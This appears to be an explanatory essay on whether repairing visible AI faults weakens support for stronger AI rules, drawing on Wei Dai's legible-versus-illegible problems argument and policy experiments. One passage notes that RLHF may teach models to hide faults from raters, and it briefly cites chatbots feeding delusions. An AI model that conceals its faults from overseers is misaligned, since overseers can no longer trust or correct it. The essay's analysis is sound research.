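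The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of the European Commission's 52-person expert group on AI. He worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), Metzinger recounted how other members had the phrase "red lines" removed, leaving only critical concerns in the final guidelines. He concluded that industry promotes ethical debates to delay effective regulation. Any delay in this case was limited, since the European Union's AI Act of 2024 banned some forms of social scoring, although it does not cover military AI.

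In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, distinguished three policy options. A government can leave ethics voluntary, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict and ban particular uses. Ochigame observed that technology companies tend to support voluntary ethics and modest technical requirements and to oppose bans. A bias fix helps these companies because it shows that a technical adjustment is available. Crowding out could also happen while the number of AI laws grows, if legislators pass rules about error rates instead of rules about use.

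Crowding out can happen without the motive that ethics washing requires, because a sincere engineer who repairs a biased model can reassure a legislature as well as a cynical one, perhaps better. Accusations of ethics washing can also discourage useful work. Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that some critics had begun to treat moral philosophy as only a public relations tool. Without moral reasoning, critics would find it hard to explain why a company's principles are inadequate.

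### Dai's argument about time

Dai had felt uneasy on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This was odd, because Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* explains the unease with an argument about which problems hold up the release of an AI system:

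1. Company leaders and government officials are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or to let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They may well go ahead despite a problem they do not understand.
3. Researchers who solve a legible problem therefore remove a reason to wait, and deployment comes sooner.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems before deployment.

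Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little expected value and may do net harm. In the comments, Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help with terrorism on request or express a wish for human extinction.

Suppose, for example, that at the start of 2027 researchers are working on two problems. At their present pace, they will solve the legible one by the start of 2035 and the illegible one by the start of 2037. Leaders will deploy a very powerful AI system as soon as every problem they understand looks solved. Some extra researchers now have to decide what to do.

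| What the extra researchers do | Legible problem solved | Illegible problem solved | Deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2035 | 2037 | 2035 | Illegible problem open for two years |
| Help to solve the legible problem | 2032 | 2037 | 2032 | Illegible problem open for five years |
| Help to solve the illegible problem | 2035 | 2034 | 2035 | Both solved in time |
| Explain the illegible problem to leaders | 2035 | 2037 | 2037 | Both solved in time |

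In the last row, the researchers solve nothing, but leaders who understand both problems wait for both solutions. Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it, and recommends it above other work. If nobody in charge understands why a solution is needed, it may never reach the AI system that companies deploy.

The example could also include a third problem, still illegible to leaders, that will take until 2040 to solve. Once leaders understand the second problem, speeding up work on it brings deployment forward from 2037 and leaves less time for the third. Research that helped when the second problem was obscure therefore becomes harmful once that problem is well known. One commenter drew this conclusion and advised researchers to change topic when this happens. Another replied that problems become legible by degrees, often because someone is working on them.

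### Less time and less attention

Dai's argument concerns the time before deployment, which is different from attention. The amount of work that researchers do on an illegible problem before deployment is

W = a × T

where a is the number of people working on it and T is the number of years they have. In the example, let 20 people work on the illegible problem and let it need 200 person-years. With deployment in 2035 they complete 160. If a repair brings deployment forward to 2032, they complete only 100, even though nobody has lost interest. Crowding out reduces a instead. If news of the repair persuades funders that AI is in good hands and only 12 people remain, they complete 96 person-years by 2035. With both effects together they complete 60.

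Evidence for one effect is therefore not evidence for the other. Dai could still be right even if a survey showed that repairs leave public concern about AI unchanged, and repairs might lower concern about a risk without affecting when companies deploy anything. Dai does note that problems leaders find hard to understand are usually obscure to researchers and funders too, so few people work on them. But on this account, obscurity causes the neglect, which would exist even if no company had repaired anything.

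A reply in the comments comes closer to describing crowding out. It criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligent AI, for concentrating on the danger that misaligned AI takes over. The reply argues that if someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public and officials would see no further reason to hold AI back, although many other problems would remain. The made-up campaign against two harms lost its support in the same way.

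Readers asked what the illegible problems were. Dai had left out examples because people tend to dismiss an obscure problem when they first meet it, but listed some a few days later in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. Much of the list is philosophy, including the nature of ethics and the theory of rational decisions, but it also includes the concentration of resources and power after AI reaches human level. Large organisations usually become inefficient because their members misunderstand one another or pursue their own interests. AI systems might coordinate much better, which would leave the biggest organisations with fewer limits on their growth.

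Dai's illegible problems thus overlap only partly with diffuse structural risks. A puzzle in decision theory can be illegible without involving incentives or institutions, while concentration of power is a structural risk that can easily be described in a sentence. People disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is illegible. One commenter said it is and complained that safety researchers ignore it in favour of alignment. Another replied that some groups find the problem obvious while others think solving alignment would make it disappear.

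Working directly on a diffuse risk does not necessarily avoid this problem. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Dai suggests that advanced AI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists, at least without a decades-long pause in AI development. A movement to solve the problem of concentrated power would attract people whose income and status depend on having promising solutions. These people would tend to overrate their solutions, which could make it harder to build agreement on a pause. A sceptic replied that no such agreement was possible anyway, so nothing would be lost.

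### Whether leaders wait

Several readers rejected the first premise. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI with other online software, which companies release early because they can use customers as testers and fix problems later.

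If leaders in the example deploy in 2030 whatever happens, researchers get three years for the illegible problem in every case. Solving the legible problem by 2032 instead of 2035 then takes no time away from that work and spares the public three years of harm. Dai responded by limiting the argument to safety problems that are likely to delay deployment. The logic still holds, but the argument applies to fewer repairs, because patching a chatbot does not bring its release forward if the company would have released it anyway.

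Carlsmith's own job may be an exception. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay an AI system because of a mediocre "model spec", the document that sets out how its models should behave. Without Carlsmith, the commenter reasoned, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the spec would be worse. Another reader noted that research on a legible problem can even encourage caution. If attackers keep finding new jailbreaks and defences keep failing, policymakers have a reason to go slowly.

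### RLHF and the need for easier work first

Researchers may also need to solve legible problems to reach the harder ones. Dai attributes this reply to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Aligning present models this way is a legible task, much more so than aligning systems whose work humans can't easily check. But the simplest plausible methods for the second task also rely on human judgement, and researchers could learn from RLHF how to build them. Dai questions how promising those methods are, and would ask Christiano whether some even less legible problem deserves the effort more.

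RLHF provides a rare chance to estimate how much fixing a salient harm speeds up AI development. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argued that the effect was small because other techniques worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, companies would have developed RLHF before long, and safety researchers were a small part of a large field. A critic in the comments disagreed, arguing that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things, and that RLHF allowed OpenAI to control this in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment.

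The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. A defender of the research estimated that an increase of that size might make human-level AI arrive one or two weeks sooner, and that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed its arrival by one to four weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go towards human-level AI. Others attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient interface, or to the stronger model underneath.

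These are guesses by people who had taken sides, but they suggest that the third premise is plausible in at least one case, since fixing a very visible fault probably helped make a product ready for sale. The size of the effect is what matters, and a few weeks would be a small loss if RLHF taught researchers something they needed for harder problems. The weeks might add up over many such repairs, though nobody in the discussion tried to estimate the total.

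### Whether obscure problems matter less

A problem may be hard to explain because there isn't much to it. One commenter worried that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems and into fruitless speculation. In a later comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a reader suggested that if people have spent years on a problem and nobody has produced a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, then leaving it unsolved is less likely to cause one. Researchers could apply this test by recording how long they had tried to produce such a story.

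The test seems reasonable for some of the philosophical items on Dai's list, many of which might wait until after people have built an AI that accepts correction. It does less to weaken the case for structural risks, because Kulveit and colleagues have explained fairly clearly how gradual disempowerment could happen, and a harm is no smaller for being harder to report when it has no specific victim or date.

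One commenter described a common view in AI safety that the dangers of AI will become obvious without special effort as systems become more capable. News reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions have already exposed some of them. Researchers who hold this view prefer to prepare solutions for when leaders ask for them. That may work for faults that show up in a product, but a slow loss of bargaining power could become obvious only after people can no longer reverse it.

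### Good changes and bad reactions

Another reader thought people should be suspicious of any argument that opposes a plainly good change because others will respond to it badly. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI can defend themselves in the same way. They too say they are working towards something good, and their work also becomes dangerous only if someone else deploys it too early. The reader thought the cases differed because a capable AI system, unlike a safety improvement, is dangerous in itself.

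There is some reason for the suspicion. One commenter said the post had made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI. If many people reacted that way, protection against mass killing would certainly weaken, in exchange for an uncertain gain in time. Crowding out is also no reason to leave a chatbot unfixed if it will help with an attack, since a company or a journalist can report the fix and also explain which problems remain.

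Dai has moved some way towards this kind of remedy. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* ends with a suggestion, from a discussion with another user, that it might be more effective to convince leaders that they have probably overlooked important problems. They would then hesitate to deploy an AI system even when the problems they knew about looked solved. This is less demanding than understanding each item on the list, but a leader under pressure from competitors can easily agree with it and deploy anyway.

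### Repairs that make other problems worse

The first commenter on Dai's post was sympathetic, but worried less about false confidence than about legible fixes that make illegible problems worse, and gave RLHF as the central example. Raters reward the answers that look best to them, so a model can learn to hide faults as well as to avoid them, and the faults that remain are harder to find. Powles and Nissenbaum had made a similar point about facial recognition, where better accuracy for a group exposed it to more surveillance. Both fixes can do harm even if nobody feels reassured by them, so neither is an example of crowding out.

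This kind of damage may be especially likely with structural risks. An AI agent that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes is a better product, which gives employers more reason to replace staff with it. A commenter under *Problems I've tried to legibilize* extended this argument to alignment research in general. The commenter predicted that markets and governments will adopt the parts that make AI useful to them and ignore the rest, and added that neither necessarily needs most people. The commenter wanted AI safety researchers to make amends with critics on the left who had made similar arguments for years, support protests and lawsuits against the companies, and spread control of AI more widely.

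Dai agreed that markets were a problem but was unsure whether concentrated power was bad in itself. Many small owners of AI would still have to compete with one another, and competition had pushed concerned company leaders into a race. Dai would rather override the market through international agreements and government regulation. Voters and officials would have to keep supporting these measures after companies had fixed the visible faults.

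## Experiments on whether a partial fix weakens support for stronger rules

Several research teams have tested whether a partial fix lowers people's support for a stronger rule. Most of their experiments deal with the environment rather than AI, and their results conflict.

### Voluntary programmes and strict rules

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Stanford University researchers Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran the closest test of forestalling. They noted that earlier research on business influence had focused on lobbying, and suspected that firms could also use modest voluntary restraints to stop people from asking for strict rules.

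Their experiments covered six environmental issues, and one of the proposed rules was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Participants learned what companies were doing voluntarily and said how much they supported strict government rules. The voluntary programmes varied in breadth (whether all firms in the industry or only half took part) and depth (how much the firms did).

Malhotra and colleagues tested voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The activists were affiliates of Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, people like these decide whether a campaign is worth its cost.

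| What companies did voluntarily | Activists' support for strict rules, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 |
| Half the firms acted | 66 to 67 |
| All firms took shallow action | 55 |
| All firms took deep action | 49 |

The number of firms that acted affected support more than how much each firm did. Support was at least 11 points lower when the whole industry acted than when half of it did, but only 6 points lower when action was deep rather than shallow. Shallow action by every firm produced 70% of the fall that deep action produced, presumably at a much lower cost to the firms.

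People can reasonably support a strict rule less after companies have acted, because the rule would achieve less if every company already did most of what it required. That could explain much of the 20-point fall in support after deep action. It is a weaker explanation of the 14-point fall after shallow action, which leaves more of the problem in place. We can't tell from the figures how far support should have fallen, since that depends on how much a strict rule would have added.

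Relatively modest programmes made voters and officials, like the activists, less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. The officials' reaction matters because they could drop a rule even while the public still wanted it. Their reaction also suggests that voluntary action can influence government without any lobbying.

When only half the firms joined, the effect almost disappeared. A rule would still be useful against the firms that stayed out, and people may have seen their absence as a sign that voluntary action doesn't work. This fits what Maxwell and colleagues predicted, that firms can prevent rules in more cases if they coordinate. On this evidence, one AI company patching its chatbot while its competitors do nothing should barely reduce support for regulation, but a joint announcement by all the leading companies could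 reduce it much more.

It is less clear how people would judge the breadth of voluntary action in AI, because companies can sign the same promise but keep it to very different degrees. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores companies' public conduct against the eight commitments they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People who hear only about the signatures may think the whole industry is acting, while those who also see the scores may see a half-hearted programme, the kind that barely changed the activists' minds.

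### A nudge and a carbon tax

In 2019, the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on a similar effect among government policies. They studied nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Their main nudge would require electricity providers to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opted out. The stronger policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton, which would reduce emissions far more but raise prices.

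In their first experiment, 201 people read about both policies and imagined they were policymakers. Half could choose only between the tax and no policy, and 70% of them chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

A repeat with new participants found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%. In a version where the researchers emphasised that the tax would raise the price of heating, transport and other necessities, support fell from 46% to 38%. Neither drop was statistically significant. Across all their environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, so the nudge changed only some people's minds.

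Another experiment varied the order of the decisions. Of the people who decided on the tax first, 61% supported it, compared with 43% of those who decided on the nudge first. The pattern was almost the same for retirement savings, where the nudge would enrol employees in a workplace savings plan by default and the stronger policy would expand Social Security, the US public pension system, paid for by higher contributions. Support for the expansion was 59% when people considered it first and 41% when they considered the nudge first.

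Considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge. It should have if people simply preferred to take one action per problem, so that explanation is unlikely. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think instead that a cheap measure gives people false hope of avoiding an expensive one.

Training in public policy did little to prevent the effect. The researchers wrote to the alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's policy school, and 641 completed the survey. More than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76% among those who considered it first and 59% among those who considered the nudge first. For retirement savings, the figures were 64% and 54%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among alumni with policymaking experience, the effect was significant in both policy areas.

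The last experiment tested whether information could remove the effect. Support for the carbon tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among those who considered the nudge first. It was 72% in another group that considered the nudge first but read that it would have only a small effect on total emissions, most of which come from other sources. This information hardly affected support for the nudge, which was 82% without it and 79% with it. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked about as well, raising support for the carbon tax to 73%.

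The original 10-point drop in this experiment was not quite statistically significant, so the evidence that information removes crowding out is less certain than it appears from the percentages. But the rise from 60% to 72% was significant, which supports reporting an AI repair together with the problems that remain.

That remedy may depend on when people get the information. Even participants who already rated the tax as more effective than the nudge became less willing to adopt the tax once the nudge was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggest that people who want to avoid a cost can exaggerate what a cheap measure achieves, and that a correction works because it makes such exaggeration hard at the moment of decision. A company's statement about the limits of a patch, published months before a vote, might have much less effect.

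### The same-problem condition

Crowding out would most threaten attention to diffuse risks if any good news about AI made people less interested in regulating it. One of the carbon tax experiments, with about 800 participants, casts doubt on such a broad effect. Half read about the green energy nudge, and the other half read about a nudge that would enrol employees in a pension plan. Everyone then read about the carbon tax. In each half, some people could adopt only the tax, and the rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

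| Nudge that people read about | Support for the tax when only the tax was available | Support for the tax when the nudge was also available |
|---|---|---|
| Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| Pension plan | 44% | 44% |

The green energy nudge cut support for the tax by 19 points, while the pension nudge had no effect. People seem to have given up the tax only when they had another way to address the same problem. The nudges were about equally popular, with 83% of the people who could adopt the green energy nudge doing so and 81% for the pension nudge, so popularity doesn't explain the difference. A general reluctance to adopt two policies doesn't explain it either, because then the pension nudge would have reduced support for the tax too.

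An AI fix would therefore displace support for a rule only if people saw both as addressing the same problem. A patch that stops a chatbot from helping with attacks might weaken support for a law requiring companies to test how their chatbots respond to such requests. It should have little effect on support for a tax on AI profits, which most people would probably see as economic policy. This evidence suggests that many of the fixes AI companies announce don't directly threaten support for proposals to address gradual disempowerment.

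The danger comes from broad labels. If a company describes its patch as progress on "AI safety", and a legislator describes a bill on concentration of power as an "AI safety" bill, people may think the patch has already dealt with part of what the bill is for. "Alignment" and "responsible AI" could cause similar confusion because, like "AI safety", they cover both faults in a single product and changes in who holds power, much as "the environment" covers both litter and the climate.

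If campaigners persuade the public that a chatbot's failure happened because a few companies have too much power, the scandal may raise support for limiting that power. News that the company has fixed the chatbot may then reduce that support.

Campaigners could keep attention on the structural risk by linking it to the salient harm through a cause that a patch can't fix. For instance, they could argue that a chatbot failed because no outside body had the authority to inspect the company. Retraining the chatbot would not give any outside body that authority.

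The experiment compared energy with pensions, which are clearly different subjects. Chatbot refusals and the concentration of power are more closely related, since they involve the same companies and technology. The effect of a fix might fade gradually as problems become less alike, or it might stop abruptly where people draw a line between subjects, but nobody has measured this for AI.

### The i-frame and the s-frame

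Behavioural scientists debate whether small measures divert support from large ones. Chater and Loewenstein (2022), in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, distinguished between looking for solutions to a social problem in how individuals behave (the i-frame) and in the system within which they act (the s-frame). For plastic waste, a recycling campaign belongs to the i-frame and a packaging law to the s-frame.

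Nick Chater and George Loewenstein long believed that measures aimed at individuals could solve major problems cheaply, but they now think this was a mistake. They found the results disappointingly modest. More importantly, they argue, focusing on individuals (the "i-frame") drew attention and support away from systemic policies, and companies opposed to regulation and taxes promoted it for that purpose. They apply this argument to climate change, obesity, retirement savings and plastic pollution, among other problems. For example, campaigns that ask people to reduce their carbon footprint can make the responsibility of oil companies less noticeable.

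Others think individual and systemic measures can support each other. People show companies and governments what they want through what they buy, and their purchases can also change what their neighbours consider normal. Systemic policies depend on people trusting and adapting to them. Some researchers also worry that dividing measures into two opposing classes could lead people to see them as rivals.

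The classes are hard to separate. The green energy nudge leaves customers free to choose, so it seems to belong to the i-frame. But it would also require every large electricity provider to change its standard contract, which is a rule for companies. The nudge that displaced the carbon tax in the experiments was therefore arguably a mild regulation rather than an alternative to regulation.

An AI repair does not fit neatly into either class. Advice to check a chatbot's answers or supervise a child's use of it is clearly in the i-frame. A patch goes further because it changes the product for every user without requiring them to do anything, but it leaves in place the competition and incentives that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind when they defined structural risk. The voluntary programmes that Malhotra and colleagues studied resemble AI repairs more than any nudge does, because companies carry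 them out without being legally required to.

### Results that point the other way

A company's action may also draw attention to an issue that people had not thought of as a matter for law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested this against the idea that corporate action makes people think the private sector has a problem under control. In two studies of politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, they found that public support for laws requiring such changes could rise when companies announced them. The effect depended on people's political orientation.

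This matters to activists who have turned to companies because the US Congress is slow and easy to block. Dana and Nadler recount that campaigners put heavy pressure on McDonald's and Walmart in the 2000s, and that both firms adopted a wide range of new internal rules. If such victories can build support for a later law, campaigners do not always have to choose between changing a company and changing the law. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention corporate endorsements when explaining a policy to the public.

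More recent experiments found no effect in either direction. In *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia to rate the effectiveness of ten climate measures. One group saw eight individual measures, such as lifestyle changes, and two systemic ones. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw five of each. All three groups then answered questions about the need for major social change, the responsibility of governments, and climate policies such as carbon taxes.

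The mix of measures did not significantly change any of these answers in either country. Support for systemic policies was high throughout, and participants held governments more responsible than individuals. They also saw little conflict between individual and systemic measures, especially in Iran.

Ghasemi and colleagues then designed a second experiment to make crowding out more likely. They assigned 624 members of the Australian public to three groups. One rated only individual measures, another rated only systemic ones, and a third took a science quiz. All the measures concerned energy, because the researchers expected crowding out to be most likely between policies on the same problem. They again found no significant differences between the groups, whether they asked about energy policies or other climate policies.

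Evidence from people's daily lives was less consistent. Members of the Australian public who said they often came across individual solutions were slightly less supportive of climate policy, but they were also less likely to think that individual solutions could replace systemic ones. Australian students with more exposure believed more strongly that systemic change was needed. These are only correlations, and people who already prefer one kind of solution may notice it more often.

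Earlier research was just as divided. In a Japanese study that Ghasemi and colleagues review, people who filled in a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of a higher carbon tax. In another study, recalling past green actions first lowered support for a carbon tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people thought about how those actions reflected their values. Other studies found that people who acted in environmentally friendly ways were no less supportive of collective action.

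### What may explain the conflict

The studies may disagree partly because reading about a fix is different from having one. In the experiment with the two nudges, everyone in the green energy half read about the nudge and rated it before deciding on the tax. When the nudge was not available, 45% supported the tax, about the same as among people who had read about pensions. Support fell to 26% only among people who could adopt the nudge. Ghasemi and colleagues' participants read about individual measures and rated them but could not put any in place, so they were in much the same position as the people who could not adopt the nudge. Their results may therefore be compatible with the carbon tax experiments.

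In 2023, Hagmann, Loewenstein and two colleagues published five further experiments that provide evidence against this explanation. Reading about individual solutions was enough to change people's views. Participants then proposed more individual solutions, held individuals more responsible and rated systemic measures as less effective. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that these participants had to come up with policies before they gave their opinions on responsibility, and may have repeated the kind of policy they had just seen.

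The difference between reading about a fix and having one suggests that completed repairs to AI systems should weaken support for rules more than proposals or promises do. People can rely on a patch that is already running if a proposed law fails, but a company's pledge to write safety standards next year gives them less to rely on, unless they expect the company to keep it.

The stronger rule also differed between experiments. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had just begun to do voluntarily. If some egg producers go cage-free, for example, a law would extend the practice to the rest, and the early switch may signal that the industry can afford it, as in Denicolò's model. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programmes. Seeing some companies adopt a good practice may well make people want a law that requires it of all companies,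 but lose interest in a law that goes further.

A company that repairs its chatbot might increase support for a law requiring all chatbots to refuse the same requests, but reduce support for a licensing authority with the power to keep unsafe models off the market. Whether support for regulation rose or fell would then depend on which policy was measured.

Beliefs about effectiveness probably matter too, but they do not fully explain the results. In Ghasemi and colleagues' first experiment, people rated systemic measures as more effective than individual ones, which may have protected support for the systemic measures. In the second, people rated the two as about equally effective, and there was still no crowding out.

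The studies that found crowding out used mainly American and Japanese participants, and Ghasemi and colleagues suspect that Australians and Iranians may be less inclined to see policies as competing. Political orientation could also matter. The effect varied with it in Dana and Nadler's studies, but Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found no consistent sign that opponents of government intervention reacted more strongly to a nudge.

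Some of the conflict may be due to chance. Ghasemi and colleagues' first experiment had about 100 people per group in each country. With groups that small, a comparison would detect a drop in support of 0.30 standard deviations, the average in the 2019 carbon tax experiments, only a little more than half the time. Their second experiment had about 200 people per group and would detect a drop of that size roughly 85% of the time. It is therefore fairly good evidence that merely reading about individual measures did not reduce Australians' support by that much, but it could have missed a much smaller effect.

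None of these experiments followed people for long. A respondent who stops supporting a carbon tax during a five-minute survey may support it again the next day, and one who shows no effect at first might come to rely on smaller measures after years of hearing about them. The choices were also hypothetical, which matters less for voters, who often exert influence by giving an opinion, than for activists, who would have to decide whether to spend money and time on a campaign.

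### AI safeguards and support for AI rules

Searches of arXiv and the web found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measured people's support for AI rules after they were told about AI companies' safeguards. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments on a related question, whether one AI risk distracts people from another. A few other studies come close to the missing experiment.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, people were more supportive of a hypothetical AI project if they learned that it had safeguards. This fits the second link in the crowding-out claim, that a fix reassures people. But someone can support a project because it has safeguards and also want a law requiring them.

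*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans saw messages describing AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Good news about AI can therefore weaken support for rules, but these messages did not describe a company fixing a problem. People may respond differently to learning that an AI system had a dangerous fault that has since been fixed.

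Polling suggests that Americans do not readily accept voluntary action in place of law. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. But respondents were choosing between options presented side by side, so the poll does not measure how many would stop asking for required review once voluntary review was running smoothly.

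Another result from the same poll looks more like the carbon tax experiments. When asked about a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred the safeguards. The AI Policy Institute presents this as evidence that voters want safeguards rather than bans. It is also evidence that support for a stronger measure fell when voters were offered a milder one that addresses the same problem. But these safeguards were binding rules, covering extreme risks and worker protection among other things, so the result is only weak evidence about voluntary patches.

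Companies may find it hard to reassure people who doubt their motives. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of US adults thought the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. A third said they did not know enough to judge, and news of a successful fix might influence them more.

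Trust in companies may not drive support for AI regulation, although distrust could make a voluntary programme less effective at forestalling rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who trusted technology firms were about as supportive of regulation as people who did not, but those who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. If that relationship between perceived risk and support is causal, a repair would weaken support for rules by making AI seem less dangerous, even among people who still distrusted the company.

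Lundgren and Tallberg also asked participants to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals, which varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than putting innovation first. Putting governments in charge, rather than letting firms regulate themselves, gave a proposal only about a quarter of that advantage. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between the two. For AI in the workplace, participants across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference either.

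People in this experiment cared more about the aim of a policy than about who ran it. That could help companies whose voluntary measures look convincing on safety, particularly in the workplace, where several diffuse risks would first appear. However, all the proposals described ways of regulating AI, and none mentioned a safeguard companies had already introduced.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. One group would read that a chatbot had helped a user plan an attack, a second would read the same story and that the company had fixed the fault, and a third would read nothing about it. Everyone would then rate their support for a law on testing chatbots and a law on the concentration of power. Comparing the first two groups would show how much news of the fix reduced support, and comparing the first and third would show whether news of the failure had raised it.

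Researchers could also vary whether one company or the whole industry had made the repair, and tell some participants how many similar faults remained. Most usefully, they could describe the two laws to some people as parts of a single "AI safety" package and to others as separate policies. If the repair lowered support for the law on concentration of power only among people told the laws were a package, the label would have caused the drop.

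## Surveys and experiments on how AI risks compete for concern

Many people who work on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, fear the reverse kind of crowding out, in which talk of human extinction draws attention away from those harms. Political scientists have tested that fear in large experiments, which give some idea of whether concern about one AI risk reduces concern about another.

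### The distraction debate of 2023

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that they helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

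Other critics were more concerned about money and political attention. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts resources and legislators' attention. A month later Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, similarly warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. *Nature* thought that extinction talk served technology companies, but Meta seems not to have seen it that way.

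The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticised the editorial for ignoring a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price thought a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe. He also argued that regulators have to deal with near and distant risks together, partly because today's decisions limit later choices. That is a good reason to pay attention to both, but people may still fail to do so.

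*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument step by step. For example, talk of extinction and investment in AI rose together, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, and that warnings about the future could too if they are very abstract and openly play down what AI is doing now. Downs's issue-attention cycle is a reason for similar caution about claims of crowding out.

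### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The participants lived in the United States, except for 1,500 in the second experiment who lived in the United Kingdom. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

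Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading no headlines.

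| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Distraction should have lowered these ratings, but only one of the six fell. That fall is hard to interpret because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few differences will look convincing by chance. They therefore corrected their P values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a difference. The corrected value for the fall in perceived impact was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

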